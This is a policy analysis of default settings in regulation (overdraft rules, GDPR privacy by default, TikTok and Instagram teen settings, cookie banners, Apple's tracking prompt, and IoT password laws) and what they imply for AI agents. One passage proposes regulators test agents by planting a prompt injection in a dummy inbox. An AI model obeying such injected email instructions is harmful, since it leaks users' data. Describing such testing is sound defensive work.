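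An agent maker has the two advantages that Willis worries about, since it designs the screen where users widen the agent's access and it gains when they agree. It can also choose when to ask, for instance just as a task has stalled for lack of permission. Websites already exploit similar advantages with their consent banners. A law that set a restrictive default for agents but let the maker ask at every task, or force a choice during setup, would repeat the weakest parts of the overdraft rule.

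Agent users differ from overdraft customers, however. In the Pew survey, over three-quarters of people who had overdrawn would have preferred a declined card to a $35 fee, and nine in ten said they had overdrawn by mistake. Someone who lets an agent send email usually wants it to send email, and a programmer who turns off an agent's prompts may want to finish the work. The companies' incentives differ too, because banks earned fees from the overdrafts that hurt their customers, whereas an agent maker earns nothing from a leaked inbox and may lose business over it.

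A high switching rate would therefore be weaker evidence of failure for agents than it was for overdrafts. Regulators could learn more by comparing makers whose users do similar work. If a sixth of one maker's users widened access and two-thirds of another's did, regulators would have good reason to suspect that the difference came from how the makers ask. Regulators could also ask users whether they know what they have allowed, as Pew did for overdrafts.

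## Privacy by default in European law

The overdraft rule changed the default for one kind of fee, whereas European data protection law sets a default for almost every use of personal data, from patient records to video apps. Each organisation has to work out which settings satisfy it. An agent that reads its user's email handles personal data, so the law already covers many agents in Europe. Regulators have applied it for more than eight years, often to companies that earn more when people share more of their data.

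### What Article 25(2) requires

Article 25(2) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), contains the duty usually called privacy by default. Unless the person chooses otherwise, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data the organisation collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can access them. The only specific outcome the article requires is that the default must not expose someone's data to an indefinite number of people unless that person acts to allow it.

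The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which must be able to show that it complies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains the duty in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). Under these guidelines, the controller must define its purpose before deciding which default settings are necessary. It can show compliance with figures, such as a fall in complaints, or with a written explanation of its reasoning. Cost may influence how a controller complies but does not excuse it from complying, and small firms have the same duty as large ones. Organisations should also apply something close to least privilege to their own employees, according to the guidelines.

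A controller that uses someone else's software should assess the risks and switch off any function that has no legal basis or does not fit the intended purpose. A company whose staff receive agents automatically unless an administrator opts out would therefore have to check those agents' settings itself. The EDPB notes that Article 25 does not directly address software producers. A producer that runs an agent on its own computers will usually be processing the data, and so has duties of its own. But the developer of an open-source agent that people run at home may never handle their data, and the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household use. Article 25 gives regulators little power over such an agent's default settings.

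The article's effect also depends heavily on how the controller describes its purpose. An agent meant to sort today's messages does not need ten years of email, but the maker of an agent meant to help with whatever the user asks can argue that it needs nearly everything. Because the duty concerns personal data, it has little bearing on purchasing mistakes, such as an agent buying the wrong television. Data protection authorities have begun to publish guidance on agents, but Europe's main decisions about defaults concern social media.

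### TikTok's public accounts for children

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises TikTok because the company has its European base there. The commission's *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited* (2023) examined the app's settings between 31 July and 31 December 2020. At the time, every new account was public by default, including those of children as young as 13. During registration, children saw a pop-up with the options "Go Private" and "Skip".

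Skipping also made the child's videos public by default, even to people who had no TikTok account. Any registered user could comment on them, and two features, Duet and Stitch, let others combine a child's video with their own. Children could restrict each of these separately. When they posted their first public video, the app asked them to confirm, with "Post Now" in black and "Cancel" in light grey.

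TikTok denied that its accounts were public by default. It argued that the pop-up made every child choose, and that children joined knowing the app's purpose was to share videos. In its view, Article 25(2) did not oblige it to pick defaults that would undermine the service's core functions. As evidence that young people knew how to tighten their privacy settings, it also cited an Australian survey in which 43% of them had done so in the past year.

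The Irish regulator rejected all of this. It found that a child who pressed "Skip" had not chosen a public account, and that the button's wording made the decision look trivial. It did not see how a private default would have spoiled the experience, and pointed out that TikTok had since introduced one. It thought the Australian children were probably reacting to problems they had already had online. A French survey found that some children did not know privacy settings existed and that children preferred accounts to be private by default.

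TikTok objected that nobody had shown strangers were misusing children's public accounts. The Irish Data Protection Commission based its decision on the risk of misuse, and held that the default had exposed every child at registration, even those who later made their accounts private. A regulator applying the same reasoning to agents could act before an agent had leaked anyone's inbox. It could also treat a setup screen that offers "Limit access" or "Skip" as a permissive default, even if the maker called it a choice.

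Only €100 million of the €345 million in fines was for the default. Another €65 million was for Family Pairing, which let an adult link an account to a child's without proving any relationship. The largest part, €180 million, was for unclear information. IAPP's *Key points of the DPC's GDPR decision on TikTok and children's data* explains that words like "everyone" did not tell children whether their audience was other users or the whole internet. An earlier Irish decision had found Instagram's public accounts for children in breach of Article 25. Germany's regulators wanted the TikTok decision to also cover "dark patterns", designs that steer people towards an option. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2023) records that the EDPB sided with them and told the Commission to add a finding of unfairness.

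The decision's effect is harder to establish. TikTok had made new accounts for under-16s private in January 2021, eight months before the inquiry opened, so the fine cannot have caused that change, although the law behind it may have. TikTok had still not paid by April 2026. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Fines* lists both that penalty and Instagram's €405 million as awaiting appeal. Irish fines become payable only when a court confirms them, and the regulator had collected about €20 million, or 0.5 per cent, of the more than €4 billion it had imposed.

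Companies also have a new way to contest these cases. In February 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* that WhatsApp could challenge a binding EDPB decision directly. The EDPB used the same kind of decision to add the unfairness finding against TikTok. A general duty is open to interpretation, so a company with good lawyers can argue about it for years. A rule that named the setting, such as "a child's account starts private", would leave less room for dispute.

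### Instagram's Teen Accounts, where a parent holds the switch

Under TikTok's 2021 private default, a 14-year-old could still make their account public later in the app's settings. In September 2024, Meta introduced stricter defaults on Instagram, automatically placing users under 18 in Teen Accounts. These accounts are private, limit messages and sensitive content, mute notifications overnight, and prompt users to leave the app after 60 minutes' use in a day. According to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts*, users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen any of these settings.

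The default seems to hold very well. WTOP's *Meta expands teen accounts to Facebook and Messenger* (2025) reports Meta's figure that 97% of teenagers under 16 stay within the restrictions. That is higher than the share of bank accounts that kept the overdraft default, but these teenagers can't leave without asking a parent, so the figure is weak evidence of what they want. Meta's *Working With Parents and New Technology to Enroll More Teens* (2025) reports that more than nine in ten active teen accounts keep the protections against unwanted content. If that broader figure includes 16- and 17-year-olds, who can generally change the settings themselves, inertia must be part of the reason too.

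Both figures exclude teenagers who escape the default by claiming to be adults. Meta uses AI to find them and move them into Teen Accounts, which suggests it thinks there are enough of them to matter. Avoiding a restrictive AI agent would be easier, since users could install a different one without lying.

Staying in the protected setting also helps little if the protections fail. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), from an American group that campaigns for stricter rules, describes tests of 47 Instagram safety features. The researchers set up accounts for invented teenagers, parents and hostile strangers, left the teenagers' defaults in place, and acted out situations where each feature should have helped. They rated 30 features, or 64%, as ineffective or no longer available. Another nine helped but had notable limitations, and eight worked as advertised. The failures included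 the sensitive content controls and protections against inappropriate contact, both central to Teen Accounts.

The 64% figure is a harsh measure of the product. The testers worked from Meta's own list of safety announcements, which still included discontinued tools, and they counted those tools the same as broken filters. Responding to another critical report on Teen Accounts, a Meta spokesperson told TIME that hundreds of millions of teenagers were seeing less sensitive content and receiving less unwanted contact. That claim and the 64% figure could both be true, because a filter that lets some sensitive content through still blocks some of it.

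A wider test in 2026 had similar results to Fairplay's. Horváth (2026), in *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten*, reports that researchers tested 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and 51 failed. The researchers could not get nine to work at all, 34 gave too little protection, and eight were too deep in the settings for a child to find. The platforms dispute several of the findings, and the researchers did not test the tools parents control from their own accounts.

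A regulator could test agents in much the same way, by connecting one to a dummy inbox with sending switched off, planting a prompt injection in an email, and checking whether the agent sent anything.

Settlements can produce weaker designs. Instagram now lets American teenagers opt out of its algorithm, which *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes as the first part of Meta's settlement over social media harms. Because teenagers have to opt out themselves, the change will probably affect far fewer of them than an automatic setting would.

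### Cookie banners and the default of no tracking

The rule behind cookie banners comes from the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which the EU tightened in 2009, though people often blame the later GDPR. Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, and advertisers use them to follow people from site to site. The directive requires a site to get consent before it stores or reads anything on the device that its service does not strictly need. The GDPR supplies the definition of consent, and in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Planet49* that a box ticked in advance does not count as consent.

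Together these rules make no tracking the default, though neither requires a banner. A site that uses only necessary cookies does not need to ask for consent. Most banners exist because site operators want visitors to agree to tracking. Article 25(2) instead governs how an organisation configures its system, and does not depend on asking every visitor.

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the consent notice on a German website in three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors. When nothing was preselected, as the rules require, and visitors had to select categories or companies themselves, fewer than 0.1% agreed to all of them. Ticking the boxes in advance raised consent sharply. More people also agreed when the notice offered only a choice between accepting and declining.

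The 0.1% consent rate doesn't measure how many people object to tracking. Many visitors ignored the notice, which counts as refusal under the European rule, and ticking several boxes is a lot of work for something that benefits the visitor very little. The experiment does show that an advertising business can't rely on people volunteering to be tracked, which explains why websites put so much effort into designing the question.

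*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent pop-ups from the five leading suppliers on 680 popular websites in the UK. It set three minimum conditions based on European law: visitors had to agree by a clear action, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. About a third treated actions such as scrolling or closing the pop-up as consent, half had no button for refusing everything, and more than half ticked optional boxes in advance.

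They then ran an experiment with 40 people to see how much the pop-up's design affected consent. Taking the refusal button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed options on that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the pop-up blocked the page or sat at its edge. The sample is small, but the legal default was the same in every version, so the differences come from the pop-up's design.

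Regulators took some time to enforce equal treatment of the two buttons. In January 2022 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies took several clicks and accepting took one. Google introduced a "Reject all" button within months. The CNIL was still finding large companies in breach in September 2025, when it fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million.

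European law has switching rules, such as the requirement that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. It has done much less to limit repeated requests. Every new site may ask again, and someone who refuses on forty sites and gives in on the next has still agreed to be tracked there. Agents could cause the same problem if users got a separate request for each connected app. A law could specify how long a "no" lasts and how the "yes" and "no" buttons may look, and an inspector could check the buttons on screen.

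### Do Not Track, and browser signals with legal force

A browser setting could spare people these banners by letting them answer once. Privacy researchers proposed such a setting, Do Not Track, in 2009, and the main browsers soon added it. When a user switched it on, the browser sent a message with every page request asking the site not to track them. No law obliged sites to comply. In February 2012 an alliance of American advertising associations promised that its members would respect the signal if users had chosen it themselves.

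Three months later, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. The alliance replied that its members did not have to honour a browser maker's choice, and Yahoo said it would ignore signals from that browser. Roy Fielding, an editor of the technical standard, wrote a patch that made Apache, then the most widely used web server software, discard those signals. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015, and the group drafting the standard closed in 2019, having persuaded few websites to comply.

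Microsoft's default was probably not the only cause. Advertisers and privacy groups had been unable to agree on what "tracking" meant, and companies that lost money by complying could stop whenever they liked. But the default gave those companies a respectable reason to stop, because websites could no longer distinguish people who objected to tracking from people who had never opened the settings menu. A voluntary scheme is hard to sustain once participants have such a reason to leave. Most agent settings are less fragile because they work without anyone else's cooperation, as when an agent ships unable to send email.

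California has since given a similar signal legal force. Its privacy law lets businesses sell personal data until the consumer objects, and one way to object is through the Global Privacy Control, a browser signal launched in 2020. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had, among other things, ignored the signal. Several major browsers still had no built-in setting for sending such a signal, so in October 2025 California passed AB 566, which requires every browser to offer an easy-to-find one from 1 January 2027.

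AB 566 does not require browsers to turn the signal on, so under Californian law, businesses will still be allowed to sell the data by default. But people will be able to opt out with a single setting instead of a separate request to each company. The equivalent for agents would be one control that withdraws an agent's access to every connected account. A law could require that control without changing any defaults.

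The European Commission took up the idea in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025. Under the proposal, people could refuse cookies with a single click, and a site would then have to wait six months before asking again for the same purpose. Websites would also have to accept choices that a browser sends automatically, and all but small browser makers would have to build the feature. News and other media services would be exempt from accepting the signals because they depend on advertising. The text had to pass both the European Parliament and the Council of national governments to become law.

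Since tracking in Europe needs consent, a European signal could convey consent as well as refusal. Regulators would then face a question the Californian law avoids, which is what the browser should send for someone who has chosen nothing. If it sends a refusal, publishers will probably repeat the objection that advertisers made in 2012. If it sends nothing, sites can keep showing consent banners. Browser makers also have their own interests. Google makes Chrome and sells advertising, and Apple's tracking prompt raised similar suspicions about a platform that sets the rules for its rivals.

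### What the rules cost, and how much of it comes from the default

Economists have found substantial economic harm after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and find that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimate that the law reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

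The last figure counts only losses, because the model bases an app's value on how much people use it and leaves out any gain in privacy. The app store was also global, so there was no similar group of apps unaffected by the law to use as a comparison. Any change that Google made to its store around the same time could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the GDPR. The halving of new apps is still the more worrying result, because nobody can know in advance which of the missing apps would have become popular.

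The law also reduced competition, at least for a while. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

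Neither study isolates the effect of a default. The GDPR also required companies to keep records, answer people who ask for their data and sign contracts with suppliers, backed by fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. A two-person app company faced all of these duties at once, and may have closed an app without thinking about its settings. Johnson and colleagues tested whether requests for consent explained the rise in concentration, and found that they did not. It seems more likely that website operators worried about liability and dropped the suppliers they least trusted or needed.

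*The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) comes closest to measuring what companies lose under the default. It used data from a company that serves online travel sites and found that the consent requirement cut the number of consumers the company could observe by 12.5%. The remaining consumers could be tracked for longer and were worth more to advertisers, which offset part of the loss. This is probably because some people had been protecting their privacy by deleting cookies, which makes one person look like several, and the remaining data became cleaner once they could refuse tracking outright. The estimate reflects the consent banners that websites actually used, many of which broke the rules, so a strictly enforced default would presumably have left the company able to observe even fewer people.

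The large app-store figures are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a default for agents. If agents had to ship with sending switched off, developers would have to change one setting, which a small firm can do as easily as Google. A general duty to justify every permission in writing would be much closer to the GDPR, and would favour companies that already have a legal department. The effect on suppliers could also recur if the law made agent makers liable for every service they connect to, because the safest response would be to connect only to the biggest ones.

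## Apple's tracking prompt: a restrictive default set by a platform

In April 2021, Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT) on the iPhone, though no law required it to. ATT turned off tracking across different companies' apps by default. While European law left each website to design its own consent banner, Apple wrote the question that every app must ask before it can track anyone, and decided how often an app may ask it.

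### What happens when an app asks

Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that lets different companies recognise the same device. Before App Tracking Transparency (ATT), any app could read the code unless the phone's owner had turned on the setting that limited ad tracking. If a weather app and a shopping app both passed the code to the same advertising firm, the firm could combine records of what the owner did in each.

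Under ATT, an app can read the code only if the owner lets it "track your activity across other companies' apps and websites". Apple fixes this wording in the prompt and lets the developer add only a short reason underneath, according to *App Tracking Transparency (ATT)*, Adapty's guide for app developers. The buttons read "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", and tracking stays off until the owner presses "Allow". *Let's Not Get Competitive About Tracking Mobile Users*, by the American privacy group EPIC, also describes a switch that refuses all such requests on the phone at once.

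Apple let each app ask only once. *requestTrackingAuthorization(completionHandler:)*, a page of Apple's instructions for developers, states that the system remembers the answer and does not ask again unless the user deletes and reinstalls the app. By contrast, the overdraft rule let banks keep writing to and phoning the same customer until the customer agreed.

If a user refuses, the iPhone withholds the identifier from the app. Apple also bans substitutes. In the 2021 version of its *User Privacy and Data Use* page, Apple told developers not to track such a user through a scrambled email address or phone number, or through fingerprinting, which means recognising a device from details such as its model, language and settings. The phone can't fully prevent these methods, because apps need some of the same information to work.

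Apple relies on its control of the App Store to deal with the substitutes. IAPP's *Apple's ad-tracking changes take effect April 26* (2021) reported that apps had to submit to a review of the new requirements to stay in the store. Apple's guidelines also forbid apps from tricking or forcing people into consenting to unnecessary data access, according to the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms. In 2021 developers had no other store for reaching iPhone owners, so removal would have cut them off from those customers.

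Unlike automatic pension enrolment, ATT makes people choose when an app asks to track them, by pressing one of two buttons. Only those who never see the prompt stay untracked by doing nothing. Most refusals are therefore decisions and provide little evidence about inertia. Apple designed the screen where people make those decisions, which became the main complaint against the company.

### How many people agree

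*Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, reports opt-in rates of 11 to 15% soon after the prompt launched. It also cites the measurement company Adjust, which reported an industry average of 38% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 35% a year earlier.

Published opt-in rates differ partly because some are a share of the people who saw the prompt and others are a share of all users, including those who switched off all requests and those whose apps never asked. The second rate equals the first multiplied by the share of users who saw the prompt. If 40% of users saw the prompt and 38% of those agreed, the same behaviour could be reported as a rate of 38% or about 15%.

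This may explain part of the gap between the early and recent figures, which come from different sources. Adjust's figure rose three points in a year, which is better evidence of a change, though a small one. Averages across apps also depend on which apps show the prompt. Developers who expect users to refuse may not show it, and leaving out their apps raises the average.

By any of these figures, most people do not agree to tracking. The share who agree is still far higher than Utz and colleagues found for unticked cookie boxes, probably because the prompt requires an answer and pressing "Allow" takes one tap.

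### What happened to tracking

The default stopped apps from reading the identifier without permission, but it did less to reduce tracking in general. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared two versions of each of 1,759 iPhone apps from the British App Store, one from before the new rules and one updated to comply with them. The average number of tracking libraries, which are pieces of code supplied by outside firms to collect data about users, stayed roughly the same. Many apps still gathered device details that could be used for fingerprinting.

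Nine of the apps obtained a shared identifier from the servers of Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Apple's rules forbid this, but Apple cannot see what an outside company's server does with the data it receives. The comparison covers only the apps' code and the data they sent, so it can't establish how many people advertisers still recognised. It does suggest that tracking people became harder for small data brokers, because they had relied on the identifier Apple now withheld.

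Large companies may also have found workarounds. In *Europe vs. App Tracking Transparency*, Tsai notes a former employee's allegation that Meta bypassed the restrictions. The allegation is disputed and does not show how common such methods are.

A bigger gap comes from Apple's definition of tracking, which covers only data that a company combines with data from other companies. ATT lets a business with many popular services follow its users from one to the next without asking them. The rule therefore doesn't cover most of what Meta, Google and Apple know about their own users, while a small game studio that buys its advertising data elsewhere needs users' permission.

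### Who paid for it

Meta expected Apple's tracking prompt to cost it about $10 billion in 2022, according to a headline on MacDailyNews' *App Tracking Transparency* page. Meta's revenue the year before was almost $118 billion, so the loss was large but bearable. Businesses that buy Meta's ads bore part of it, and many of them were small shops with no other affordable way to find customers.

The economist Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues, some of them at Meta, used a randomised experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram to measure what such businesses stand to lose. Some ads used data about what people did outside Meta's services, such as buying from a shop's website, and others did not. Without those data, the median cost of gaining one extra customer rose 37%, from about $44 to $60. They concluded that small advertisers would probably suffer most.

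The experiment removed the data for everyone in the comparison, whereas ATT affects only iPhone owners who refuse tracking. Meta had also not yet adapted its systems to work without the data. The 37% is therefore probably an upper estimate of ATT's lasting effect. It also measures only the cost to advertisers and leaves out any benefit to people who preferred not to be tracked.

App makers faced a related problem because personalised ads paid for many free apps. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found that smaller publishers depended heavily on data from outside companies, while the bigger platforms had enough of their own. Its *Targeted advertising* quotes one advertising company's view that Meta and Google could still follow what people did after seeing an ad. A rule that treated every outside developer alike therefore harmed smaller publishers more than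 the big platforms.

Many people predicted that free apps would start charging. A four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, reported by PPC Land, compared Apple's store with Google's, where ATT did not apply. It found that ATT raised the likelihood that an app charged an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points, or about seven apps in 10,000. Publishers seem to have kept advertising and accepted lower returns, or found other ways to raise money. However, the figure covers only upfront prices, and many apps earn money from subscriptions or in-app purchases.

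Apple stood to earn more if apps moved from advertising to payments. As the German competition authority recorded, Apple often takes a commission when people pay inside an app but generally gets no share of the app's advertising revenue. Kesler's figure suggests that the move to paid downloads was tiny. It doesn't show whether Apple's own advertising business gained, which is what the complaints in Europe were about.

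### What the competition authorities objected to

Advertising and media associations complained to France's Autorité de la concurrence before ATT started. In March 2021 the Autorité declined to block ATT but kept investigating. Four years later it fined Apple €150 million for abusing its dominant position between April 2021 and July 2023. The Italian competition authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025. Neither authority objected to asking people before tracking them. The Autorité accepted that aim but faulted how Apple had carried it out.

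Both decisions are based on a duplicate request for consent. Consent given through Apple's prompt is not valid under European data protection law, so a developer that wants to track people must also show its own consent screen. According to the French authority's analysis, people had to agree on both screens to allow tracking, while one refusal was enough to stop it. Suppose that 60% of people would agree to each request and that the two answers were independent. Only 36% would then agree to both. The real loss is smaller because someone who has agreed once is more likely to agree again, but a second screen can only lower the number of people who allow tracking.

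Apple argued in the French case that changing the prompt would weaken it. France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, disagreed, advising that a minor change could make the prompt a valid consent form while keeping refusal as easy as acceptance. The CNIL's view carries weight because it had fined Google and Facebook for making refusal too hard and had no obvious reason to favour advertisers. In its summary of *Practices implemented in the sector for mobile application advertising on iOS devices* (2025), the Autorité treated the CNIL's opinion as a sign that the extra complexity was avoidable.

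The Italian Competition Authority (2025) similarly concluded that Apple should have let developers get consent in a single step with the same level of privacy. The French decision also covered unequal treatment. Until iOS 15, Apple did not ask users of its own apps for consent to advertising, and the CNIL fined it separately for this. Afterwards, Apple showed them one screen, while other developers still needed two.

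Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), focused its case on unequal treatment and raised three preliminary concerns. Apple's definition of tracking left out its own practice of combining data from the App Store, Apple accounts and devices. Users of other companies' apps could face up to four consent screens, against at most two for Apple's apps. Apple's wording encouraged people to accept Apple's advertising but refuse other companies' advertising.

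The prompt for other companies' apps listed the option to refuse first, while Apple's own advertising prompt put "Turn Off Personalised Ads" at the bottom. *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the blogger Nick Heer, who thought this detail particularly damning.

Apple replies that it applies the same rule to everyone. According to 9to5Mac's *The eight changes Apple is making to App Tracking Transparency in Europe*, Apple says its own apps show no tracking prompt because they do not collect the kind of data the prompt covers, and that outside apps that do not collect such data need not show it either. This is correct under Apple's definition of tracking, but Apple wrote that definition, and it suits a company that already has a lot of data from its own services. Whether the rule is neutral depends on whether people care about data passing between companies or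 about how much any single company knows.

Apple said it would appeal the Italian fine, and its French appeal was still undecided after a procedural ruling in April 2026. MacRumors' *Apple Warns App Tracking Transparency Could Be Disabled in Europe* (2025) reports that Apple had also warned it might withdraw the prompt from European users, and had complained that regulators' proposed solutions would undermine it. A platform can threaten to remove a default it set voluntarily, which it couldn't do if the law required that default.

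### The German settlement of August 2026

Germany closed its case on 17 August 2026 without a fine or a formal finding that Apple had broken the law. Apple rejected the preliminary assessment but agreed to binding commitments for seven years, and an independent trustee will check that it keeps them. Apple had four months from receiving the decision to introduce the new design. PPC Land and 9to5Mac describe these changes to the prompt:

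| Feature | Original prompt | Redesigned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons | "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow" | "Reject" and "Allow" |
| Look | Small window with a warning hand | Full page, no warning hand |
| Description | Uses the word "track" | Does not use "track" |
| Developer's explanation | One or two sentences | Up to 4,000 characters |
| When the app may ask again | After the user reinstalls it | After one year |

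Developers can also combine Apple's question with the one that data protection law requires, so that one answer counts for both. If they keep the screens separate but link them, users who refuse on the developer's screen will not see Apple's prompt. The Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, said the purpose of these changes was a free and informed choice and that the authority was not trying to raise consent rates.

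The settlement legally covers Germany, but Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that the changes will apply in almost all EU countries. According to documentation cited in a developer's post in Apple's *App Tracking Transparency* forum, only the new prompt will be available in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania from iOS 27.2. Poland's regulator, UOKiK, opened its own investigation in November 2025. It suspects that Apple may have misled users about how well ATT protected them while strengthening its own position in advertising.

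The settlement has critics on both sides. The German advertising association ZAW (2026) welcomed the authority's view that Apple had favoured its own advertising and saw grounds for damages claims, but also found weaknesses in the decision. Markus Reuter, writing for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, argues in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* that the changes weaken a warning that had served people well and will make them read through manipulative information to refuse.

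Reuter has a point about the 4,000 characters, which give a developer room for a sales pitch as well as the facts that the law requires. The annual request will matter more to people with many apps. Someone with 40 apps could face 40 prompts a year if every app used the new allowance, though far fewer will probably ask. The authority could have achieved equal treatment without this change by holding Apple to a single request as well.

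The new prompt will also help show how much the old design influenced people. If consent rises sharply in Germany but stays flat in countries with the old version, the wording and symbols probably caused many refusals. A small change would suggest that most people's answers reflected what they wanted. The comparison would need care, because developers will change their explanations at the same time.

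### What a platform could do about agents

A phone's operating system could withhold contacts, messages and the contents of the screen from an agent until the user agreed to share them. An agent running on the phone could not bypass this by wording a request cleverly or misreading an instruction. ATT suggests that such a default is much more reliable than a company's promise about how it will use data it already has. Once an agent has copied the user's emails to its maker's servers, the phone cannot control what happens to them, just as Apple cannot control what happens to data on Umeng's servers.

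Many agents also work outside the phone. OpenAI's dots have their own computers and sign in to websites there, so a restriction in the iPhone's software would not stop a dot from opening the user's webmail. The email provider or the browser would have to enforce the limit. A law that relied on app stores would cover only some agents, and might encourage developers to design agents that avoid them.

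Platforms that make their own agents would have the same conflict of interest as Apple. A phone maker could require third-party agents to get permission to read messages while giving its own assistant built-in access. This rule might sound like a privacy measure, but it would help the phone maker's assistant even if every rival were equally safe. Wolters Kluwer's *Additional Data Protection Rules for Thee But Not for Me* describes the German case as one about Apple's regulatory power over other companies in its operating systems. This power would be greater with agents, because refusing access to messages can make a rival useless, whereas refusing the advertising identifier only makes a company's ads less profitable.

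The German settlement suggests terms that a law could set in advance. A platform could choose a stricter default than the law required, but its own agent would have to ask the same question, with the same buttons in the same order. The platform's definition of access would have to include data it already holds. One valid answer from a user would count for both the platform and the agent's maker, so that a rival would not need consent twice when the platform needed it only once. The platform could still restrict an agent that failed a security test, provided its own agent had to pass the same test.

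Without such terms, rivals would depend on competition law, which is slow. The French authority received a complaint in October 2020 and imposed a fine in March 2025. The German authority opened its case in June 2022 and needed more than four years to obtain a new prompt. Meanwhile, developers could comply with Apple's version, stop using the identifier or leave the iPhone.

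## Security laws on factory settings: passwords and the Cyber Resilience Act

Apple's prompt led to years of dispute because advertisers lost money whenever someone refused tracking. California and the United Kingdom legislated against a setting that hardly anyone defends, a factory password shared by every unit of a camera or router. The European Union has since adopted a much broader duty to sell products in a secure configuration, which covers software and therefore some AI agents.

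### Shared passwords and the Mirai botnet

Makers of cheap cameras, routers and video recorders often gave every unit of a model the same username and password, and many owners never changed them. In 2016 a malicious program called Mirai began scanning the internet for such devices and trying a short list of factory logins. Each device it entered joined a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that an attacker controls remotely, and helped find others. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) followed the botnet for seven months and put its peak at 600,000 devices.

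The attackers used these devices to flood websites with traffic. One early attack, on the blog Krebs on Security, exceeded 600 gigabits per second. Another hit Dyn, a company whose servers help browsers find websites, and made many popular sites unreachable. Most owners of the hijacked cameras probably noticed nothing, so they had little reason to change their passwords.

### The laws in California and the UK

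The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) requires makers to give connected devices reasonable security features. Its password clause took effect on 1 January 2020 and applies to devices that people can log into from outside the local network. Under Justia's *2018 California Code* (2018), such a device counts as reasonably secure if each unit has its own preprogrammed password, or if the user must create a new login before first using it. The clause is a safe harbour rather than a ban on shared passwords, so a maker that shipped one could still try to argue that its device was reasonably secure in some other way.

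Private citizens cannot sue under the law. The state's Attorney General enforces it, and it names no specific penalty, according to FKKS's *California Passes New Connected Device Cybersecurity Law*. California later gave makers another way to comply, which is to meet the criteria of a security label that follows guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and pass an outside test or inspection, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

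The British rule took effect on 29 April 2024 and is stricter. Under *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* regulations, passwords must be unique to each product or set by the user. IoT Security Foundation's *UK PSTI Executive Brief* (2024) adds that they must not be easy to guess, and gives a maximum penalty of £10 million. For the largest companies, the maximum is 4% of worldwide revenue. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rule. *The teeth of the UK's IoT security legislation*, which is based on the draft, explains that a device in its factory state may still use a shared password, but only to let someone set it up and choose a unique one. The rule covers software only if it comes with the device or the device needs it, so it does not cover an agent that someone installs on a computer they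 already own.

There is little good evidence on how much either law achieved. The size of the Mirai botnet is a poor measure, because it had already shrunk to about 100,000 devices by the end of February 2017, nearly three years before California's clause took effect. Neither law replaced the devices already in people's homes. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5% of infections, according to research summarised by eSecurity Planet, and the laws help in those countries only if makers change the password on every unit, wherever they sell it. Many makers probably do, since it is simpler than keeping a less secure version for other markets, but that is a guess about manufacturing costs.

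### Why this default is easy to mandate

An inspector can test compliance by buying two units of the same camera and comparing their passwords. The maker cannot defend itself by arguing about the product's purpose, the way TikTok did over its public accounts. Users lose almost nothing, because a unique password printed on a sticker gives them the same access to the camera. Nobody profits from shared passwords beyond a small saving in production, so makers have no reason to talk customers out of the protection the way the banks did.

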